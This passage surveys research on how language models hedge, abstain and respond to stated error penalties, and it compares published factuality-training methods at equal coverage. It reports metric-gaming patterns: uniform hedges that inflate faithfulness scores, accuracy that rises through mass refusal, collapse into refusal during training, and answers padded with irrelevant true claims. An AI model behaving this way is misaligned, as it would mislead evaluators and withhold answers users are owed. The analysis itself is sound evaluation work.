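Researchers disagree about what a hedge should match. Work on linguistic calibration compares a model's wording with the truth. In an early version, Mielke and colleagues (2022) sorted replies into "don't know", uncertain and confident. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) defined a text as calibrated if readers can use it to make predictions whose stated probabilities turn out to be right. They trained Llama 2 7B to include phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance of" in long answers, and rewarded text that led to calibrated answers on related questions. The model was better calibrated than models trained for factuality, with comparable accuracy.

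Faithful hedging instead matches the wording to the model's own uncertainty, which researchers usually estimate from how often a claim recurs in repeated answers. If a model gives the same wrong date in all 20 samples, a faithful answer states the date without a hedge, whereas a calibrated answer would hedge it. Faithful hedging therefore can't warn readers about errors that a model makes consistently.

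Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, gave each claim a decisiveness score from 0 to 1 for how confidently the answer stated it, and a confidence score for how often 20 other samples agreed with it. The faithfulness of an answer is

1 − the average difference between decisiveness and confidence

Suppose an answer contains two claims with confidence 1.0 and 0.4, and states both with decisiveness 1.0. The differences between decisiveness and confidence are 0 and 0.6, which average 0.3, so the answer's faithfulness is 0.70. If adding "possibly" to the second claim lowers its decisiveness to 0.4, faithfulness rises to 1.

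Across 16 models and ten datasets, the average score without special instructions ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Models usually wrote decisively even when their sampled answers disagreed. Instructions to express uncertainty raised the averages only to between 0.50 and 0.62, even when Liu, Yona and colleagues chose the best prompt for each model and dataset. They then wrote prompts that described the model as good at sensing its own uncertainty and gave examples of hedging. These prompts raised averages by up to 0.30 over the default, with little effect on accuracy. Human raters preferred the answers to those from a simple hedging prompt 83% of the time.

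A model can score well on this measure without hedging selectively. The score averages answers evenly over confidence levels from 0 to 1, so a model that always writes decisively scores 0.5, while one that gave every one-claim answer the same hedge, with a decisiveness of 0.5, would score 0.75. That is higher than any model's average with the ordinary prompts, and equal to the best results that Liu, Yona and colleagues report for their own prompts on PopQA, a set of trivia questions. The higher scores may still reflect selective hedging, but the score alone can't show it. With the ordinary prompts, the correlation between average decisiveness and average confidence across datasets was weak or absent for 14 of the 16 models.

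### Training models to express their own uncertainty

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained the confidence scores and the wording separately. In the first stage, a model writes an answer and gives each sentence a confidence score. The reward depends mainly on how well these scores match the consistency of the model's samples, and less on accuracy, calibration and format. The model also predicts how faithful its own scores are, and training gives more weight to good answers for which this prediction was accurate. In the second stage, another model rewrites the answer with hedges that match the scores.

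The separation lets a developer change the style of hedging without retraining. It also prevents the model from learning to repeat one stock phrase, which reinforcement learning tends to encourage. According to Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, faithfulness scores don't penalize this repetition.

The models were trained on 2,000 PopQA questions and tested on ten datasets, including mathematics and science. The table uses a revised faithfulness score because the original is sensitive to how a model's confidence is distributed.

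| Model and method | Faithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 0.60 | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained and reworded | 0.82 | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 0.54 | 55% |
| Qwen3-8B, MetaFaith prompt | 0.63 | 51% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained and reworded | 0.83 | 57% |
| GPT-5, MetaFaith prompt | 0.61 | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, MetaFaith prompt | 0.70 | 78% |

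The small trained models were more faithful than the much larger GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the improvement carried over to subjects outside the training data. The trained models also did about equally well at all levels of confidence, while the untrained ones did worst when confidence was low. This is evidence that the trained models hedged selectively, because a uniform hedge would fit some levels much better than others. Their better overall results are less surprising, since the training reward and the test both compared stated confidence with the consistency of samples.

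A faithful hedge is informative only to the extent that the model's confidence predicts whether its answer is right. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues also measured the Brier score between the models' underlying confidence and the correctness of their answers, where lower is better. The trained Llama scored 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 a model would score if it were 50% confident in every answer. Although Llama's hedges accurately reported its confidence, that confidence was, on average, a poor guide to whether its answers were right. Qwen's confidence was more useful, with a score of 0.19.

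### What the reader keeps and what the scores miss

The museum date example shows what the reader gets from each approach. Suppose the threshold is 75%, and the samples support the full date, 12 March 1931, at 35% and the year alone at 80%.

| Approach | Text the reader sees | Loss or error that common scores miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cut | No date | Conformal success rates count an answer with nothing left as fully supported, and the share of claims kept doesn't show whether the most important one remains |
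| Blur | "It opened in 1931." | Precision and F1@K give "1931" the same credit as the exact day |
| Hedge | "It may have opened on 12 March 1931." | Claim counts can ignore the hedge, and the original faithfulness score gives a uniform hedge 0.75 |

Cutting is the easiest to measure but gives the reader the least, because nothing in the remaining text shows that a date is missing. Blurring produces a statement that is probably true but omits the exact day. Hedging gives the reader the model's best guess, which is useful to someone who can look it up but risky for someone who will copy it into a guidebook.

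Developers can also combine hedging with blurring. "It opened in 1931, possibly on 12 March" states the year as a fact and offers the day as a guess. If the day is wrong, the answer may lose precision, even though the reader was warned and can still use the year. If the day is right, recall against a reference list may count it in full despite the hedge. A proper score would have to judge each level of detail separately and compare the strength of the hedge with the chance of being right.

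## Tests of whether models follow a stated penalty for errors

A model that follows the confidence threshold for answering should answer fewer questions as the penalty for errors rises. If a right answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0, the threshold is 50% at a penalty of 1, 91% at a penalty of 10 and 99% at a penalty of 100. Researchers can test this without training a model by writing the scoring rule into the prompt and changing only the penalty.

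### Raising the penalty in the prompt

Wang and colleagues tested this with RiskEval. Their prompt included the scoring rule, with penalties of up to 100 for errors, but not the threshold. Ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, had to either answer each question and state their confidence or reply "ABSTAIN". The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school maths problems).

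The models' abstention rate and stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty rose. Telling the models to use that confidence to decide whether to answer also made little difference. The prompts with and without this instruction both asked for "your best answer", which may have encouraged the models to answer.

Wang and colleagues compared each decision with the one the rule gives for the model's stated confidence. Policy consistency is the share of questions on which the two match, and normalized regret measures the size of the mismatches. If a model states 80% confidence and answers at a penalty of 9, where the threshold is 90%, its regret on that question is 0.10. On the two harder sets, consistency was high at penalties up to 5, where a confident model should answer under the rule, and dropped abruptly at penalties of 10 or more.

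The researchers then ignored the models' decisions and applied the rule to their stated confidence. The table shows results on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. A right answer scores one minus the threshold, a wrong answer loses the threshold, and always abstaining scores 0.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Policy consistency | Score, model's own decisions | Score, rule applied afterwards |
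|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3-Next, with reasoning | 94% | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

The rule improved the scores of all ten models, but none scored higher than it would have by always abstaining. Most of the gain on this set probably came from answering less, and GPT-5-nano's score got close to zero because it withheld nearly every answer. Stated confidence was more useful on GPQA, where the rule raised every model's average score across all penalties by 0.02 to 0.16.

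Regret relies on stated confidence, so it can make an overconfident model look good. Qwen3-Next had the lowest regret of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, 0.025, but its score was −0.79. Its regret was low because a stated confidence of 94% usually justifies answering at a penalty of 10.

### Rewards for abstaining

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) varied all three payoffs. They tested GPT-5 mini on PopQA questions and let it answer or say "I don't know". If it abstained, they asked for its best guess, which showed how many right answers it had withheld. The second column below applies the threshold formula to each set of payoffs.

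| Right / wrong / "I don't know" | Answer threshold | Errors it declined to give | Right answers it kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 / +0.4 | 70% | 48% | 90% |
| +100 / −1 / +0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 94% |
| +1 / −100 / +0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 91% |
| +1 / −1 / +40 | Never answer | 78% | 68% |

Changing the reward for saying "I don't know" affected the model much more than changing the penalty for errors. Multiplying the penalty by 100 should have made the model abstain on almost everything, but its behaviour hardly changed. Multiplying the reward for abstaining by 100 had a large effect, though still smaller than it should have been, since abstaining was then worth 40 times as much as a right answer.

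I-CALM is a prompt that combines the first set of payoffs with a request for a confidence score and five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. The table shows its effect per 100 PopQA questions, calculated from the published coverage and error rates.

| Model | Prompt | Answered | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Question only | 97 | 45 | 52 |
| | Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29 | 23 | 6 |
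| | I-CALM | 56 | 36 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Question only | 100 | 56 | 44 |
| | Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 70 | 48 | 23 |
| | I-CALM | 71 | 48 | 23 |
| Llama 3 8B | Question only | 96 | 31 | 66 |
| | Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| | I-CALM | 45 | 22 | 23 |

I-CALM removed 22 to 43 wrong answers per 100 questions, along with 8 to 9 right ones. A much simpler instruction had the same effect on Gemini. That instruction made Llama refuse almost every question, while I-CALM did not.

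Zong and colleagues also compared I-CALM with a filter that shows the same number of answers, chosen by stated confidence. They measured how much more often each method withheld wrong answers than right ones, and report that I-CALM was 28.7% better on average. It was 78% better for Llama and 16% better for Gemini, but 8% worse for GPT-5 mini.

Removing the payoffs from the prompt raised GPT-5 mini's coverage from 56% to 76% and its risk from 36% to 43%. Removing only the request for a confidence score lowered coverage to 25%. Announcing payoffs can therefore make a model more selective, even if it doesn't respond correctly to their size.

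### Offering abstention and stating a threshold

A prompt that states a scoring rule also tells the model that it may abstain. To separate the two effects, *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) gave the threshold directly, in wording from Kalai and colleagues, with and without the added line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The main test used 12 versions of open models with three to eight billion parameters, taken from different stages of training. The table gives average abstention rates on 500 trivia questions.

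| Prompt | No threshold | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The added line raised abstention by about 70 points at every threshold. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% didn't increase abstention with or without the line, and without it abstention fell by 5.5 points. Other changes in wording also affected abstention more than the threshold did. At a threshold of 75%, abstention ranged from 9% to 55% depending on the phrasing, and the 55% rate came from a sentence that only gave permission to say "I don't know".

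Moon also checked whether models declined a question at one threshold but answered it at a higher one, which should never happen if a model's beliefs stay the same. Without the added line, the models did this on 13.5% of questions on average, and one did it on 40%.

The flat abstention with the added line is harder to interpret. Abstaining at all three thresholds would be right for a model with less than a 50% chance of being correct, by its own estimate, on nearly every question, but these models could have answered more. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was true, adjusted the resulting probability using questions with known answers, and showed only the answers above the threshold. At 50%, this external filter gave about 33 right answers and 13 wrong ones per 100 questions, compared with about 6 right and 1 wrong with the added line.

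The filter was less reliable on questions from a dataset it had not been calibrated on. When calibrated on TriviaQA and tested on PopQA, it scored lower than always abstaining at a threshold of 75%. When calibrated on PopQA and tested on TriviaQA, it was too cautious, though it still beat the added line at a threshold of 50%.

### Confidence as a cause of abstention

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* that models do use confidence when deciding whether to answer, although the results above could suggest otherwise. The researchers turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions and measured a model's confidence as the probability it gave to its chosen option, corrected for overconfidence. They then asked the questions again with an option to abstain.

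GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong and declined the rest, so abstaining removed 34 right answers and 23 wrong ones per 100 questions. Its earlier confidence was a far better predictor of which questions it would decline than their difficulty or wording. It was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%.

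To test whether confidence caused the abstentions, Kumaran and colleagues changed it inside Gemma 3 27B, an open model:

1. They recorded the model's internal activity on 25 questions it answered confidently and 25 it answered with less confidence, all correctly.
2. They subtracted the second average from the first, which gave a direction in the model's activity that represents higher confidence.
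3. While the model processed new questions, they added this direction to its activity or subtracted it.

The model abstained on 28.2% of questions without the intervention, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. This is good evidence that something in the model's confidence signal controls abstention. However, the researchers chose the two groups by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. The direction may therefore partly represent a tendency to abstain, which would make some of the effect unsurprising.

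### Using confidence with the wrong cut-off

A model can use its confidence to decide whether to answer and still ignore the stated penalty if it always uses the same cut-off. If the model in the earlier 100-question example answers whenever it is at least 77% sure, whatever the penalty, it answers the same 70 questions every time, getting 62 right and 8 wrong.

| Penalty | Score with the fixed cut-off | Best possible score |
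|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | 58 |
| 3 | 38 | 38 |
| 9 | −10 | 20 |

This model decides whether to answer based only on its confidence, and its decisions happen to be perfect at a penalty of 3. It answers too rarely at a penalty of 1 and far too often at 9. Its decisions would change a lot in an experiment that varied its confidence, but not at all in one that varied the penalty.

In their last experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told models to rate their confidence privately, compare it with a stated threshold between 0% and 100%, and abstain if their confidence was lower. GPT-4o did abstain more as the threshold rose, but not in the right proportion. When its confidence was 80%, it should have been equally likely to answer or abstain at a threshold of 80%, but this happened at a threshold of about 46%. A one-point rise in its confidence offset a 1.8-point rise in the threshold.

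The figure was 1.05 for DeepSeek, close to the ideal of 1, and 0.66 for Gemma. Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at most of the thresholds with GPT-4o's prompt, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that made it abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. Its results therefore reflect a well-chosen prompt, and a user's own wording might not work.

### Training on the requested threshold

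If models ignore the stakes because they were never trained on them, training could fix the problem. Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with prompts that requested thresholds of 60%, 75% or 90% and rewards that matched the request. They compared the trained model with two systems that filter the unchanged model's answers, one using the model's calibrated confidence and the other using the separately trained selector described earlier. The table shows coverage on 200 TriviaQA questions.

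| System | 60% | 75% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, told the threshold | 78% | 78% | 76% | 75% |
| Model trained on the requested threshold | 30% | 30% | 27% | 25% |
| Filter on calibrated confidence | 47% | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained selector | 46% | 34% | 10% | 1% |

Training made the model more cautious at every threshold but barely taught it to adjust to the requested threshold. At a threshold of 90%, it still answered 27% of the questions and got 24% of those wrong. A control model whose rewards always assumed a threshold of 75% adjusted about as much.

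On 2,000 other questions, at thresholds not used in training, the trained model's average score was +0.009, compared with −0.141 for the untrained model, +0.024 for the filter and +0.042 for the selector.

One difficulty is that the threshold affects training only when some of a model's replies to a question abstain and others don't. Suppose a model writes eight replies and attempts an answer in each, getting five right and three wrong. Training compares each reply's reward with the average of the other seven. A higher threshold lowers all eight rewards by the same amount, so right answers are 0.43 above the average of the others and wrong answers 0.71 below, whether the threshold is 60% or 90%.

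Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on written examples that answered a question only if the model's calibrated confidence was above the stated threshold. After training on thresholds of 50% and 90%, the model answered 31% of questions at a 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. Training on four thresholds worked better, and the model answered 64% of questions at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But when a sentence was added to the prompt asking for a reply of only a few words, the model answered 93% of questions at 75%, so its abstention depended on the wording of the prompt.

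### Three explanations

Miscalibration explains some of the failures, such as those of the overconfident Qwen3-Next in RiskEval, but not those of GPT-5-nano, which gave an average confidence of 51% and kept answering at penalties that required more than 90% confidence.

Moon tested whether models can apply the rule when they are given the probability. The prompt gave a model its own answer, the probability that the answer was correct (for example, 70%) and the threshold, and the model chose whether to answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means switching exactly when the rule requires and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 models averaged 0.04. Some models partly relied on their own assessment instead of the stated probability, which makes the result harder to interpret. The average rose to 0.18 when the prompt described an unnamed quiz question instead of a real one.

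The small models had trouble turning the rule into a decision, especially when shown a real answer. Two larger ones, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 on the test with real questions, but raising the threshold hardly changed how often they abstained on their own answers. A model that can apply the rule to a stated probability therefore may not use it unprompted. According to Moon, a 2025 study by Cheng-Kuang Wu and colleagues found that frontier models chose better when the prompt split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating expected value, which also suggests that part of the problem is combining the steps.

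Lack of practice is plausible but harder to test, because outsiders don't know which scoring rules developers used in training. The improvement from training on four thresholds instead of two supports it, though the model trained on four also saw 50% more examples. Training with rewards can also fail for other reasons, such as the collapse into refusal described earlier. The most informative test would be to train a frontier model on a wide range of stated penalties, which none of these experiments did.

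The evidence on the small open models points most clearly to a failure to apply the rule. Results for larger commercial models conflict. GPT-4o and most of the models Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more at higher thresholds, while those in RiskEval hardly reacted to penalties. RiskEval's models had to work out the threshold from the penalty themselves, and its commercial models were mostly the small, cheap versions. Either difference could explain the conflict.

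### Stated penalties and long answers

All of these experiments used questions with one correct answer, and Kumaran and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions. Zong and colleagues leave to future work the study of long answers that contain several claims, and Wang and colleagues warn that confidence and abstention may work differently in open-ended writing.

A penalty stated for a long answer, such as the earlier 20-claim biography, is ambiguous because it could apply to the whole text or to each claim. A model could also react to a higher penalty by cutting claims, hedging them or making them vaguer while answering just as many questions, and a test that counts only refusals would miss these changes. To detect them, an evaluator would need to ask for the same biography at several penalties and measure precision, recall and hedging each time.

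The closest experiment so far is the one by Gong and colleagues described earlier, in which prompts stated a target share of correct claims rather than a penalty for errors.

It is also unclear when a model would assess its confidence in a long answer. In I-CALM, asking for a confidence score prevented excessive refusal, and a single answer needs only one score. A biography would need a score for every claim, either in the text, where it would interrupt the reader, or in a hidden draft. Requests for long answers also tend to include instructions about length and style, and Moon's results suggest that even a short instruction of this kind can change how often a model abstains.

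## Published methods re-run and compared at equal answer rates

Most of the training results described so far come from the people who proposed the methods. Three papers from 2026 test other people's methods. One re-ran five of them, one compared trained abstention with a confidence filter at equal coverage, and one counted the correct answers lost to prompts and similar interventions. The last two papers also promote their own methods, so their comparisons need the same scrutiny as the earlier results.

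### Five methods re-run

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, by Pratuat Amatya and colleagues, covers five ways of training a model to state fewer falsehoods. Their inventors used different models and measured success differently.

| Method | Training | Inventors' main measure |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Fine-tunes the model on its own answers to factual requests, then uses DPO to favour more precise answers | FActScore precision |
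| FactAlign | Labels whole answers and single sentences as good or bad, then trains on the labels | F1@100 |
| KnowRL | Gives +2 for a right answer, +1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, plus terms for format and factual reasoning | Accuracy, leaving out refusals |
| FactGRPO | Uses the reward for precision, detail and relevance by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues | VeriScore precision and F1@K |
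| FAITH | Estimates whether the model knows the answer, writes the estimate into the prompt and rewards replies that fit it | Precision on questions the model should know, and a score that credits refusals |

Amatya and colleagues first rebuilt each method in its original setting, using the released code, data and models where these existed. They could not fully reproduce any method's results. The table gives one or two results for each method, in percentage points unless marked as percentages.

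| Result | Published | Re-run |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME, gain in biography precision over standard training | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| FLAME, win rate for helpfulness against standard training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign, change in F1@100 after retraining | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL, SimpleQA score of the released model | 1.9% to 4.6% | 2.0% to 5.7% |
| FactGRPO, biography precision | 25.9% to 47.1% | 35.8% to 36.9% |
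| FAITH, gain in precision without its retrieval stage | +1.2 | +0.3 |

FLAME reported that training for factuality did not reduce helpfulness. When Amatya and colleagues re-ran the method, the resulting model was more precise than one with standard training, but GPT-4 Turbo, acting as judge, preferred its answers only 37.7% of the time. The re-run used substitutes for the original reward models, which had not been released, and for the original judge, which OpenAI had retired. These substitutions may explain part of the difference.

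FactAlign's results differ between models. The released model gave 32.4 supported and 12.0 unsupported claims per answer, compared with 30.5 and 14.7 for the model it was trained from. More caution alone can't produce both changes. But when Amatya and colleagues retrained a small model without the general-purpose examples used in the original training, F1@100 fell. The original FactAlign experiment without those examples had also shown a slight fall, so the gain seems to depend on including them.

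KnowRL's rewards favour answering over refusing only when the chance of being correct is above two-thirds, and this made training fragile. Four runs ended with the model refusing 97% to 100% of the training questions. Two used the learning rate in the released code, which is ten times the paper's rate, and the other two skipped an initial fine-tuning stage. Only a run with the paper's learning rate and the initial stage kept refusals near 0.2%. This collapse into refusal resembles the one Che and colleagues analysed, but nobody has tested whether it has the same cause.

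The FactGRPO re-run is weak evidence about the method at full strength, because it had only 400 training steps, about a tenth of the original number. Precision rose slightly and the number of supported claims fell, from 12.1 to 10.9 in biographies. The FAITH model never refused a question, although its estimator classified 17% to 56% of the questions as unknown, depending on the dataset. The truthfulness score credits appropriate refusals, but there were none, so it measured only accuracy.

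### Scores that rise when the model says less

KnowRL's published gain on SimpleQA is the one that reproduced best, and counting the answers shows where it came from. Amatya and colleagues ran the released model and its starting model on 500 questions. The percentages they report imply these counts:

| | Starting model | KnowRL |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 51 | 465 |
| Right | 9 | 2 |
| Wrong | 440 | 33 |
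| Right, as a share of questions attempted | 2.0% | 5.7% |

The score nearly tripled while the number of right answers fell from nine to two. The refusals were sensible, since they removed 407 errors and seven right answers. But KnowRL presents the score as accuracy, so a reader would reasonably take the increase to mean that the model knew more. The score is also very unstable because it is based on only two right answers, and a third would have raised it to 8.6%.

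To compare the five methods, Amatya and colleagues used each to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and tested the resulting models with the same set of judges. The table shows results per 1,000 SimpleQA questions. The last column, F, is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right among attempted | F |
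|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 34 | 154 | 812 | 18.1% | 0.057 |
| FLAME | 32 | 117 | 851 | 21.5% | 0.056 |
| FactAlign | 32 | 155 | 813 | 17.1% | 0.054 |
| KnowRL | 32 | 146 | 822 | 18.0% | 0.054 |
| FactGRPO | 52 | 534 | 414 | 8.9% | 0.066 |
| FAITH | 49 | 951 | 0 | 4.9% | 0.049 |

FLAME raised accuracy on attempted questions by 3.4 points. It declined 39 more questions and gave 37 fewer wrong answers and two fewer right ones. That is a good tradeoff for most users, but the accuracy gain may be due to chance, because each model attempted fewer than 200 questions and the standard error of the difference is about four points.

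FactGRPO has the highest F, although it gave only 18 more right answers than the untrained model and 380 more wrong ones. As with F1@K, another attempt raises F whenever its chance of being right exceeds half the current F, which here is about 3%.

The same method works in the opposite direction on long answers. Each model wrote biographies, and VeriScore checked the claims. A further step removed claims that a language model judged irrelevant to the request.

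| Model | Claims per answer | Supported claims | Precision | Precision after relevance filter | F1@K after relevance filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 0.342 |
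| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 0.036 |

FAITH has the best precision and an average of 0.4 supported claims. Its first training stage uses questions with answers a few words long, and after that stage the average biography had shrunk from 274 words to three. Its precision also depends on how answers with no claims are scored. Amatya and colleagues gave them a precision of zero, and leaving them out would have raised FAITH's precision from 10% to 78% on Alpaca-Fact, a set of general factual requests.

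The only significant gains over the untrained model were in FAITH's precision and in FactGRPO's F1@K on biographies, which rose by 0.017, both measured after the relevance filter. On TruthfulQA, FactGRPO lost about 18 points of accuracy and FAITH about 25, while the other three methods stayed within two points of the untrained model. The final training stage, which contains each method's distinctive reward, changed precision and F1@K by less than three points from their values after supervised fine-tuning. In these small runs, the fine-tuning examples had already fixed the length and format of the answers.

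### Scoring choices that outweigh the methods

Amatya and colleagues also scored the same answers in several ways. The five models that write full biographies differ by at most seven points in precision, and several scoring choices changed the results by more than that.

| Choice | Effect on identical answers |
|---|---|
| K between 5 and 29 | The untrained model's F1@K on biographies runs from 0.442 down to 0.331 |
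| Relevance filter | Precision falls by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact |
| The subject's Wikipedia article as evidence instead of web search | The untrained model's precision falls from 35.1% to 14.0% |
| The open model gpt-oss-120b as judge instead of GPT-4o | Up to a third of the TruthfulQA grades change |

A shift that affects every model equally does not distort a comparison, and raising K mostly left the order of the methods unchanged. But raising K can determine whether a small gain is significant. When the re-run FactGRPO model was added to the pool used to calculate K, K rose from 20 to 23 and FactGRPO's one significant gain was no longer significant. Changing the evidence source did change the order. FLAME and FactGRPO scored below the untrained model with web search but above it with Wikipedia, which supported only about two-fifths of the claims that web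 search supported.

Chance adds to the uncertainty. When VeriScore processed the same answers twice, it extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them.

The re-run FactGRPO models also padded answers with true but irrelevant claims, like the early model that wrote about immigration law instead of Leon Wildes. One of them, asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, wrote that it had no information about him and then described what garden designers do. The answer earned 0.93 out of 1 for factuality and 0 for relevance, which can add at most 0.1, so the relevance term can't outweigh a paragraph of true but useless claims. About two in five long answers from each method contained at least one such claim.

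The relevance filter also makes mistakes. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing the automatic verdicts. Where the two agreed, 99% of the claims the filter kept were relevant, but so were 45% of those it removed. VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Automatic scoring therefore tends to understate precision, and a relevance filter may discard a good deal of useful detail. These rates could differ for an ordinary mix of claims, because the sample contained equal numbers of each combination of verdicts.

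### Comparing models at the same coverage

The models in the SimpleQA table answer anywhere from 15% to 100% of the questions, so it is hard to tell which abstains best. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example, in which one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first has lower risk, but the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

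A risk–coverage curve settles this for any system with a confidence score. The area under it is the average of the risks when the system gives only its most confident answer, its two most confident, and so on, and lower is better. Suppose a model answers five questions, two of them wrongly:

| Answers from most to least confident | Risk at each coverage | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Right, right, wrong, right, wrong | 0, 0, 0.33, 0.25, 0.40 | 0.20 |
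| Wrong, right, right, right, wrong | 1, 0.50, 0.33, 0.25, 0.40 | 0.50 |

Both rankings have the same risk when the model answers everything. The second has a much larger area under its risk-coverage curve because its most confident answer is wrong, and that error counts at every level of coverage.

A model that has learned to abstain has no cut-off to adjust, so it gives a single pair of risk and coverage values, not a curve with an area to measure. Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore set the cut-off of a confidence filter so that it answers the same number of questions as the trained model, then compare the two risks.

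### Splitting risk into answering and distinguishing

At a fixed coverage, a model can lower its risk by giving better answers or by choosing better which ones to withhold. Zhang, Wang and colleagues separate these by following each question from the untrained model to the trained one. Here is an invented example with 100 questions:

| Untrained model | Right after training | Wrong after training | Declined after training |
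|---|---|---|---|
| 70 right | 51 | 1 | 18 |
| 30 wrong | 4 | 4 | 22 |

The trained model answers 60 questions and gets five wrong, so its risk is 8.3%. The 30 original errors fell by three because training corrected four answers and spoiled one, and by another 22 because the model declined those questions. This leaves

30 − (4 − 1) − 22 = 5

Dividing by the number of questions answered gives the general formula, where r₀ is the untrained model's error rate and c is the coverage:

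risk = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

G_ans measures answering ability as the net number of corrected answers divided by the number of questions answered, which is 3/60 in the example. G_dis measures distinguishing ability as the share of declined questions that the untrained model got wrong, which is 22/40. Declining questions at random would give a G_dis of about 30%, the untrained model's error rate.

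A filter on the untrained model's answers can't correct any of them, so its G_ans is zero. If it withheld the same 40 answers, 8 of the remaining 60 would be wrong, a risk of 13.3%. The trained model's risk would be five percentage points lower, and none of that difference would come from better choices about when to abstain.

The formula is exact, but G_dis, like the labels in refusal-aware tuning, scores each refusal by what the model could answer before training. If the model learns an answer during training but then refuses to give it, G_dis scores that refusal as good.

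### Abstention training against a filter

Zhang, Wang and colleagues applied the formula to TruthRL. They did the TruthRL training themselves, on three models of seven or eight billion parameters and three datasets of short factual questions. They compared the results with filters that use different confidence signals on the models before TruthRL training. The figures are averages over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

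| System | G_dis | G_ans |
|---|---|---|
| TruthRL | 84.3% | 5.1% |
| Filter on the average probability of the answer's words | 59.5% | 0 |
| Filter on the model's probability that its answer is true | 74.8% | 0 |
| Filter on agreement in meaning among ten sampled answers | 84.6% | 0 |

TruthRL seems much better than the weakest filter at choosing when to abstain, but on average it is no better than the strongest. On TriviaQA with Qwen2.5 7B, for example, TruthRL's risk was 16.2% and the strongest filter's was 22.1% at the same coverage of 72.7%. Better answering lowered TruthRL's risk by 6.1 points relative to the filter, and slightly worse abstaining raised it by 0.2.

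This suggests a simple alternative, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues call TAPS, for "train for accuracy, then post-hoc select". The model is trained with right-or-wrong rewards, and a filter then selects which answers to show. For the filter, they used agreement among samples and also a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether an answer is right.

The next table gives the average risk at each trained method's coverage. UCPO is a reinforcement learning method that adjusts the value of abstaining during training to keep the model from collapsing into refusal.

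| Trained method | Its risk | Sampling filter, untrained model | TAPS with sampling | TAPS with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 25.5% | 22.6% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward 0 | 26.9% | 31.3% | 27.4% | 26.0% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than filtering the untrained model's answers. Comparing them only with the unfiltered model would have shown a large fall in errors and missed this. TruthRL beat the filtered untrained model by 4.4 points. TAPS with a probe did better still, but by only 1.5 points on average across three versions of TruthRL, and it won 17 of 27 comparisons.

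That small lead comes entirely from Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before answering. On that model, TAPS with a probe had 5 points less risk than TruthRL. On the other two models, its risk was 0.3 points higher. The two approaches seem about equally good, and TAPS seems easier to adjust.

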